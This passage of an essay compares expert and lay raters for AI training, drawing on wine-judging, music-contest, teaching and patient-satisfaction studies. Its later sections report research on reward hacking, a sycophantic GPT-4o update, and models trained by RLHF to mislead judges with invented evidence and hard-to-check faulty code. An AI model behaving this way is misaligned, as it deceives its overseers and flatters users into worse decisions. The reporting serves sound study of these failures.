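If experts are to set a standard, an expert who judges the same work twice should give it about the same score. Other experts should roughly agree, and irrelevant facts, such as the order in which works are judged, should not affect the score. Wine and music competitions are good places to test this because organisers can secretly serve judges the same wine several times, and many music contests decide the order of performers by lot.

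### The same wine, poured three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the judges at the California State Fair every year from 2005 to 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 judges worked in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight of 30 wines, and Hodgson served some of the wines three times from the same bottle without telling the judges. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

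The medal groups make this a strict test, because a one-point difference in a judge's scores can move a wine from silver to gold. But a borderline score can't explain a difference between bronze and gold. Judges may also become stricter or more generous yet still rank the wines in the same order. Such judges count as reliable in a study of wine experts summarised by UC Davis, and a developer who collects pairwise preferences instead of scores would hardly notice the change.

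Keeping only the consistent judges may not help. Hodgson told The Observer that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next, according to an extract in Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine* (2013). Luck would produce the same pattern. If each of 70 judges had a 10% chance of appearing consistent by luck, about seven would do so each year, but on average fewer than one would do so two years in a row. A developer who screens raters with a few repeated items could easily select the lucky ones.

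Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than the wines they liked. If that is true of other experts, they will be better at ruling out bad outputs than at ranking good ones, which is a reason to use them to judge whether outputs meet a minimum standard. The test had no untrained tasters, so it can't show whether lay people would have been more consistent.

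### Trained and untrained drinkers

Judges who can't repeat their own scores can't agree closely with each other either. But they may still share tastes that show up when researchers average many ratings.

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) used 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings to test whether people prefer more expensive wines. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines, priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, and rated each one as bad, okay, good or great (1 to 4). Neither the drinkers nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. About 12% of the drinkers had some training, such as a sommelier course.

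The researchers fitted a line for each group, with P as the price in dollars:

untrained drinkers: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln P

trained drinkers: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln P

| Price of the bottle | Untrained drinkers | Trained drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| $15 | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

Untrained drinkers liked more expensive wines slightly less. Trained drinkers seemed to like them more, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.095), and Goldstein and colleagues say only that the relationship is "non-negative". The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger (p = 0.015). The $100 row is the least certain because few of the wines were expensive. When the researchers left out the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines, the remaining prices ran only from $6 to $15, but both trends were steeper.

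These are small differences between averages. Price and training together explained about half a percent of the variation in ratings, so they would be almost useless for predicting what a particular person thought of a particular wine. Like the general readers in the fiction study, the drinkers could disagree about nearly every item and still have an overall preference as a group.

Price is also a doubtful measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux wines, so trained drinkers who prefer expensive wine may partly have learned to agree with critics. Another possibility is that people with keener palates are more likely to take wine courses. The tastings can't distinguish between these explanations.

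Goldstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Weil in which drinkers tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses. Two held the same wine, and the third held the same producer's wine from a much better or worse vintage. The drinkers were right 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who were right were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one.

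That result is weak evidence that ordinary drinkers don't share the experts' taste, because most of the correct answers were probably guesses. If 12% of drinkers could tell the wines apart and the other 88% guessed with a one-in-three chance of being right, about 41% would answer correctly (12 + 88/3). About 29 of every 41 correct answers would then come from people who couldn't taste the difference. Their preferences would split evenly, which could hide a clear preference for the good vintage among the few who could taste it.

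### The order of performance

At the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, twelve finalists play over six evenings, two each evening. The organisers draw the order by lot before the first round, so it should be unrelated to talent. *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) analyses data from eleven competitions and finds that the order affected the results anyway. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top (Ginsburgh, 2003, *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*). Those who played on the first three evenings took 16 of the 44 places in the top four, and those who played on the last three took 28.

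One possible cause is that every finalist plays a concerto written for the competition, which is new to the judges too. Ginsburgh and van Ours suggest that the judges become less severe as they get used to it. Someone grading AI answers may likewise become less severe as they get used to a new rubric, which is a reason to start with practice answers that don't count.

Only experts judged the pianists, so a fair comparison with the public needs a different contest. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, used 70 national finals in which countries chose their song for the Eurovision Song Contest. Juries decided 44 of them and telephone votes decided 26. The researchers put each song's place in the running order on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last), and its final rank on a scale from 0 (winner) to 1 (last place). They then fitted the line

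expected rank = a + (1 − 2a) × place in running order

The line always passes through the middle of both scales, so one number, a, describes it completely. If order has no effect, a is 0.5 and every song has an expected rank of 0.5. For telephone votes, a was 0.623, so the first song had an expected rank of 0.623 and the last song 0.377, a gap of 0.246. For juries, a was 0.532, which gives a gap of only 0.064. In a contest with 11 songs, singing last instead of first improved a song's expected rank by about 2.5 places with the public and 0.6 with a jury.

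Familiarity with the songs doesn't seem to explain the difference. In 17 other finals that the public judged after seeing the songs in earlier rounds, the gap was 0.282. But the two kinds of contest took place in different countries and years, and Haan and colleagues describe the jurors as experts "or at least" carefully selected people. The difference was also much smaller for winners. In a 2003 working paper, Haan and colleagues report that winners' average place in the running order was 0.641 with telephone votes and 0.609 with juries, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Juries may therefore make the middle rankings fairer without making the choice of winner much fairer.

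*Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) compares juries and viewers on the same songs, since both voted in the Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012. The correlation between singing later and ranking higher was 0.21 for viewers and 0.14 for juries of music professionals. Both variables are ranks on the same scale, so these figures are comparable to the gaps of 0.246 and 0.064. The juries again did better, but with only 101 songs the difference could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore too small to confirm or rule out an advantage for experts.

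Experts did no better than those viewers at New Wave, a contest for young pop singers. Its 10 to 15 judges hold up a score immediately after each song, and the correlation between score and running order was 0.19. The procedure may partly explain this, since Eurovision's juries rank all the songs together and can reconsider the early ones. Later singers may also perform better because they have watched their rivals and try harder, in which case some of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality rather than errors by the judges.

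A larger jury can't remove an order effect if every juror hears the performers in the same order. *The effect of sequential order on player's performance*, a registered trial, tests whether providing information reduces this bias at Japanese piano competitions, where the first few players score lower at every level. AI developers have an easier solution, which is to show each rater the outputs in a different random order. The advantage of a late position then goes to different outputs and averages out across raters.

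### When experience makes judgment reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. The situation must have regular patterns, so that the same signs usually go with the same outcome. The experts must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those patterns. People can feel sure of a judgment when neither condition holds, so their confidence is not enough reason to trust it.

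Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

The conditions depend on the task as well as the profession. A wine judge can learn to recognise cork taint because it has a regular chemical cause and a colleague can confirm it immediately. But a judge deciding whether a wine without faults deserves silver or gold is never told a correct answer afterwards. This may be why judges are more consistent about wines they dislike, though Hodgson's results don't show how many of those wines had a fault.

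Radiologists work with fairly regular patterns, but their feedback is slow and incomplete. When a radiologist reports a suspected cancer, a biopsy soon shows whether the report was right, but a missed cancer may be discovered years later at another hospital. Hospitals can partly make up for this by training radiologists on old scans with known outcomes.

A translator who gets a date wrong may hear about it from a reviser the same day and can confirm the mistake by checking the original. Without a reviser, the translator gets little feedback, because a client who can't read the original doesn't know anything is wrong. Sentence rhythm is harder to learn from feedback, since two good revisers may want different changes.

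A literary editor who tries to predict which novels will succeed has the worst conditions of the four. The results take years, depend on publicity and luck, and never include the manuscripts the editor rejected. Like the typhoid doctor, the editor can also make a prediction come true, if the publisher spends more promoting the books the editor believes in. The same editor may still be very reliable at spotting continuity errors, such as a character's eyes changing colour partway through a novel.

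Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions matter less when experts have time to check their answers. A physician who looks up the maximum dose of a drug doesn't need years of feedback to get it right. Developers can make experts more reliable on factual questions by giving them reference works and time to use them, but experts can't look up whether a story has a convincing voice.

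### Scoring the same AI output again

People who rate AI outputs usually get little feedback. A physician who approves a chatbot's answer rarely learns what happened to the patient, and many tests don't involve a real patient.

Lin and colleagues had nine experts score business ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. Nobody had tried these ideas, so the scores couldn't be checked against sales. About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are exact eighths, so they could come from as few as eight scores. They are weak evidence that experts' standards change, and they don't establish by how much.

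If experts often change their scores, nobody should expect a model to match them perfectly. Before any adjustment, the language model in this study gave the same score as its closest expert 34% of the time. The experts matched their own earlier scores only slightly more often, 37.5% of the time. These match rates make the model look better than it was, though, because its errors were larger. Across all the experts, 54% of its scores were at least two points off, whereas none of the experts' repeated scores moved by more than one.

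The model's agreement with the experts also varied by criterion. After adjustment, it matched their scores for technical validity 36% of the time, but for innovativeness only 4%. Lin and colleagues think the harder criteria require outside knowledge and value judgments, which the text of a proposal doesn't supply. This can't be the whole explanation, because market size surely requires outside knowledge too, and the model matched those scores 34% of the time.

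Experts also disagree about AI outputs, even when the work is closer to their daily practice. The HealthBench physicians split on more than a fifth of the cases, and in Jha's data, the two experts judging an item chose differently about half the time. A developer who asks one expert about each output will therefore get many scores that a second expert would not have given.

### What a panel adds

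Defenders of experts usually point out that nobody has to rely on just one. Suppose a single judge's scores have a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in them reflects differences between the works that judges in general would recognise, and 60% is noise. If five judges score every work independently, averaging their scores leaves the 0.40 unchanged but cuts the noise from 0.60 to 0.12, a fifth of its size. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12) = 0.77.

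The Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the figures for groups of readers in the fiction study, extends this result to panels of other sizes:

| Number of judges | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

The first few extra judges help most. Going from one judge to five adds 0.37 to reliability, while going from five to ten adds only 0.10. If we treat the HealthBench physicians' kappa of about 0.36 as the reliability of one physician, five physicians together would have a reliability of 0.74.

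Even a single judge's scores are useful. A wine judge who gives the same bottle silver and then bronze may still be giving some information about the wine. A reliability of 0.4 implies a correlation of √0.4 = 0.63 with the average verdict of a very large panel. If the scores follow a bell curve, one judge would put two randomly chosen works in the same order as the large panel about 72% of the time, and five judges' scores, averaged together, would do so about 84% of the time.

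But the formula treats anything the judges share as a real difference, including a shared bias. Suppose that 0.30 of the 0.40 comes from the quality of the performances and 0.10 from the running order, which is the same for every judge. The average of five judges still has a reliability of 0.77, but quality accounts for only 0.30 / 0.52 = 58% of its variation. Adding more judges could not raise that share above 75%.

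If each judge instead sees the performances in a different random order, the 0.10 becomes part of the noise. The reliability of the five-judge average falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5) = 0.68, all of which now reflects quality. Because the average is a better guide to which performance was best even though the judges agree less, a developer who chose the procedure with the highest agreement would have kept the biased one.

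## Whose ratings predict later results?

Judges who share a bias can agree with one another and still be wrong. Researchers can sometimes detect the bias by checking whose ratings predicted later results, as long as those results exist and nobody's opinion decides them. For example, a student does well or struggles in the next course regardless of what anyone thought of the teacher.

### Calculus professors and the courses that follow

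Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' evaluations of their calculus professors with the marks those students earned later. They used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students to professors at random. Calculus is a prerequisite for compulsory courses in statistics, physics and engineering, so a bad calculus class can affect students' later marks whatever subject they plan to study.

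At most universities students choose their professors, which makes later results hard to interpret. Suppose two professors teach equally well, and strong students average 80 marks in later courses while weak students average 70. If 80% of one professor's students are strong and only 20% of the other's are, their classes will average 78 and 72, a six-mark gap caused entirely by the mix of students. Random assignment gives both professors roughly the same mix, so differences that persist over many classes must come from the teaching. Carrell and West checked that the assignment was random. Only 4 of their 160 tests suggested an uneven mix of abilities, when chance alone would produce about eight.

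The real differences between professors were much smaller than six marks. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus results by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly half a mark out of 100. The effect on later courses was about the same size. If students had chosen their own professors, differences between their students could easily have hidden effects this small.

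Marking didn't distort the results either. All calculus professors used the same syllabus and exams, and each marked one question for every student taking the course, so a lenient marker would raise scores in every class, not just their own.

Professors with better evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). If the scores follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two professors would have better calculus results about 62% of the time, but better later results only about 40% of the time. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth on evaluations. Higher ratings went with worse later results even on the question that asked students how much they had learned.

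We can be fairly confident that the evaluations didn't identify the professors who helped students most in the long run. The evidence that popular professors did lasting harm is weaker. In Carrell and West's model, the correlation between a professor's effects on calculus marks and on later marks is about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But when they ranked professors by the model's estimates, the correlation was −0.68. That figure may be exaggerated, because the model estimates both effects together from the same classes, so an error in one can push the other in the opposite direction. The −0.31 may be exaggerated for the same reason. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West said only that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement.

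The study had no expert raters, so it can't show whether other professors would have predicted better. Students whose professors had taught for more than three years did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may keep more closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance. They also cite Jacob and Lefgren's finding that school principals' evaluations of teachers were the best predictor of pupils' achievement. That is some evidence for expert raters, although principals see a teacher's work for years, far longer than the ten minutes a paid rater may spend on an AI tutor's.

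### Learning more but feeling it less

We can't tell from the Air Force records what the popular professors did differently. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019), the researchers controlled the teaching. They randomly assigned students in introductory physics at Harvard to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, in which students work on problems instead of mostly listening. Both groups got the same content and handouts. Each student took one class of each kind, according to Meristem's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, so a few generous raters in one group couldn't have produced the result.

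Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, they agreed more strongly after the lectures that they had enjoyed the class, learned a great deal and had an effective instructor. The team repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same result.

Students are the best judges of whether they enjoyed a lecture, but these students mistook the ease of following an expert for a sign of their own progress. One class of each kind isn't enough to show whether they would have corrected that mistake after a term of active classes and a disappointing exam.

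A chatbot that explains a proof smoothly could mislead its users in the same way, because someone who follows every step may still be unable to produce the next proof alone. Instead of relying on students' sense that they understand, developers of AI tutors can give them new problems to solve without help. An expert rater can check that the explanation is correct, but would have to guess how much a beginner will remember.

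### Satisfied patients

Whether patients' ratings of their care predict later results is more disputed. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their care overall and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, after adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

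| Most satisfied quarter, compared with the least satisfied | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

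The figure for deaths comes from 36,428 of the patients, of whom 1,396 died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients like doctors who agree to their requests, even for tests and drugs they don't need, and that unnecessary care sometimes does harm. But the risk of death didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. In the two middle quarters it was 8% and 2% higher than among the least satisfied, and both differences could be due to chance.

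The study was observational, so the most satisfied quarter of patients may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, very ill people may depend on their doctors more, like them more and also die sooner. When Fenton and colleagues excluded patients in poor health and those with three or more chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but a survey can't measure illness very precisely.

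*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* uses the same survey but separates deaths that medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction was significantly linked only to the deaths that care can't prevent. If doctors were harming patients by pleasing them, we would expect the reverse, although there may have been too few preventable deaths to detect a link. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, and doctors may well spend longer with people who are seriously ill. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, compared with the 75% who would have moved if ratings were pure chance. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, gave further methodological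 reasons why the link might be spurious.

Most other research points the opposite way. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*. They counted 429 positive associations between patients' experience and the safety or effectiveness of their care, 127 cases with no association, and few negative associations. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, likewise concluded that better experience goes with better outcomes and less use of health care.

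Doyle's count can't be entirely due to cheerful people rating both their doctor and their own health highly. Associations were positive in 29 of 40 cases where clinicians or medical records supplied the outcome, compared with 61 of 97 where patients rated their own health. The count has other weaknesses. A trivial association counts as much as a strong one, a single study can contribute many, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Most of the evidence is also observational, so anyone who dismisses Fenton's result for that reason has to discount Doyle's too.

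*Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* points out that researchers can't ethically assign patients to a dissatisfied group. But they can randomise something that affects satisfaction, such as whether doctors are trained in communication. Doyle and colleagues cite an analysis in which patients' odds of following their treatment were 1.62 times higher when their doctors had received this training. Good communication may therefore help cause the results that patients' ratings predict.

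The evidence on safety alone is weaker. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, found a consistent positive association in 7 of 30 studies, mixed results in 17 and no association in 6. No study linked worse experience to safer care. King and colleagues rated this evidence as very low certainty. They work for a charity that runs patient surveys for health services.

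Some of these associations reflect past events rather than predict later ones. In one of the studies, patients who had suffered a complication or other harm in hospital gave their doctors, nurses and overall care lower ratings. These patients had already experienced the harm when they gave their ratings. A person who rates a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears has no such experience, so the hospital surveys give little reason to trust that rating.

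### Good answers and bad decisions

Even an accurate rating of an answer may be a poor predictor of how the answer will affect a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

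When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one only about 69% of the time. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one, significantly worse than the group without chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without chatbots.

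Part of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The rest came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

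These models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions and clearer advice. Physicians also set the right answers using their own judgment rather than real patients' outcomes, so the study measures whether people reach the decision experts would want.

Still, neither experts nor lay people could have detected most of these failures by rating answers in isolation. A physician may grade a model's reply to a complete case description, but many patients will leave out details and never get that reply. A lay rater reading someone else's answer doesn't have to decide which symptoms to mention or which of two suggestions to believe. The studies of medical answers described earlier all have this limitation, because both groups rated finished text.

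Replacing the raters with another test of the model alone didn't improve predictions of users' results either. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were at best weakly related to real people's.

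A better test would use both groups. Target users would hold the whole conversation and decide what to do, and physicians would then judge the decision. This way, users would not have to judge whether the answer was accurate or physicians guess whether it was clear, since a confusing answer would lead to bad decisions.

### Theatre projects and prizes

In the arts, ratings can be checked against whether a project succeeds once it is funded. Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared the crowd on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects, with a panel of national theatre experts. They examined 120 theatre projects, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The two groups agreed more often than not. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down, and these projects did about as well as the ones both groups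 liked.

The experts' rejections were therefore a poor warning of failure. But the comparison can't show that the crowd judged better. Kickstarter projects that miss their funding target get nothing, so a play that the experts liked and the crowd ignored may never have reached the stage. With so few projects, a moderate difference in success could have gone unnoticed. Backers may also help a play succeed by buying tickets and bringing their friends.

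Experts can also make their own predictions come true. Ginsburgh and van Ours studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, where the random running order affected how the jury ranked the pianists. They found that pianists whom the draw helped went on to better careers, so the ranking itself must have helped them. A developer who checked the jury's ratings against the pianists' later careers would therefore overestimate how well the jury had recognised talent.

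A work's reputation decades later is the closest thing the arts have to Hume's test of time. Ginsburgh compared awards such as the Oscars and the Booker Prize with the later standing of films and books. Prizes correlated with commercial success but poorly predicted which works would last.

Ginsburgh's test, like Hume's, isn't independent of critics and schools. If prizewinners had lasted, that would prove little, because later critics might have been copying earlier ones or remembering the prize. Their failure to last is harder to dismiss, because the prize gave them an advantage. Ginsburgh's result shows at least that one generation of experts often can't predict the next generation's verdict, so a model trained on today's critics may learn preferences that soon look dated.

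### Where results can choose the raters

Lay ratings best predict later results when the rater has already experienced part of the result, as hospital patients have, or when the public's response is itself the result, as it partly is in theatre. They are much less reliable for learning, where the effort is unpleasant now and the benefit appears later. In teaching, developers have little reason to choose between expert and lay raters, since they can test students a month later.

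There is little direct evidence that expert ratings predict later results. None of the medical studies covered here compares physicians' ratings of chatbot answers with the health of people who followed the advice. Trials and patient records can support physicians' warnings about a drug, but not their opinion of which answer a worried parent will understand and act on.

There may be no independent result against which to check ratings of a poem's quality or a novel's voice. Sales measure popularity and prizes measure the approval of juries, so choosing raters by how well they predict either would decide in advance whose opinion counts.

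## What happens when a model is trained toward lay approval

Developers usually can't wait months or years to learn whose ratings were right, so they train on what people approve of now. Suppose lay raters slightly prefer medical answers with fewer warnings. If a developer uses their ratings only to compare two finished models, this preference shifts the scores a little but doesn't change the answers. If the developer trains on the ratings, training favours leaving out warnings, along with anything else that raises approval. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

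### The best of 16 answers

The simplest way to pursue lay approval, which requires no training, is to have a model write several answers to the same question and keep the one that lay raters like best. With 16 answers, if approval follows a bell curve, the chosen answer will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

Choosing better-liked answers changes their other properties too. If a property also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of r with approval, choosing an answer that is x standard deviations better liked changes that property by r × x standard deviations on average. Suppose clarity has a correlation of 0.3 with approval, and the number of necessary warnings has a correlation of −0.2.

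| Answers to choose from | Approval | Clarity | Necessary warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.53 | −0.35 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +0.97 | −0.65 |

Choosing the answers that lay raters approve of most reduces warnings even if the correlation between approval and warnings is only −0.2. A correlation that small is easy to overlook, since approval accounts for just 4% of the variation in warnings. The most approved of 16 answers typically has fewer warnings than about 64% of the model's ordinary answers, and for the most approved of 1,000 the figure is 74%. Clarity improves at the same time, so a developer who checks only what lay raters can see will find nothing wrong.

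### When more selection makes answers worse

Each column of the table rises or falls steadily. If overall quality had a constant positive correlation with approval, stronger selection would always improve quality, though by less than the approval scores suggest. In practice, quality can rise at first and then fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its choices, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score peaked and then declined. For the best of n answers, the true gain followed

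gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the gain peaked at 16 answers (d = 1.35), it would disappear at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced InstructGPT, gave a different curve that also rose and fell.

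Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from relationships that hold for ordinary answers but not extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range because they explain more. A reward model trained on such answers learns to score long ones highly. Selection then favours answers much longer than any the raters saw, and the extra words no longer explain anything. The team had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

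The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also used a large reward model as the rater, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score they could reach rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which grows by only 40% over this 500-fold range. They found that optimising a reward model is much like choosing among normally distributed scores with a noisy judge, so the best-of-16 example is a reasonable simplification.

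These experiments measure only the errors a reward model makes in predicting its raters' choices. Gao and colleagues point out that raters can also choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, which the experiment couldn't capture. More lay ratings would make a reward model better at predicting lay approval, including approval of an answer that omits a needed warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

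On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that is, more prone to excessive agreement or flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI didn't report how much each one contributed, so we can't tell from this case what the ratings would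 have done alone.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced designers of model behaviour, not physicians or therapists, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' vague doubts against the users' approval. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

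By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI was convinced from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI was monitoring users' feedback, among other evidence, that weekend, so lay opinion may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. A click after a single answer can measure something very different from an opinion formed over days of use. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

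OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still judged by users, but later. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to invite volunteers to try some models early. The biggest change for expert raters was that behaviour problems could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user tests looked good. This is close to the expert veto that defenders of divided authority propose.

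One case can't show how often such a veto would be right. OpenAI didn't report how many earlier updates had made its testers uneasy but turned out to be fine. If testers object to half of all good updates, an objection is weak evidence that an update is bad.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training on approval, using tasks whose answers they could check. They trained two small, now old models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged 500 outputs from each model, 250 from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which.

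For the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained one version on votes from Arena and another on people's ratings of similar arguments. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes.

For the programming task, ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task. A pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available.

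| | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Reading, trained on ratings of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judges' errors, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase must come from how it presented the wrong answers. In the second case, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

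The judges put in no less effort after training, still using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more believable. The programs had become harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and its mistake was easier to find.

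These judges weren't complete beginners, and the programmers had relevant training. Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability, so physicians or senior engineers might have done better. But the results suggest that credentials aren't enough if raters only have time for a shallow check.

### Why flattery wins votes

A model can also win approval by telling people they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 Americans. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of them.

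In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

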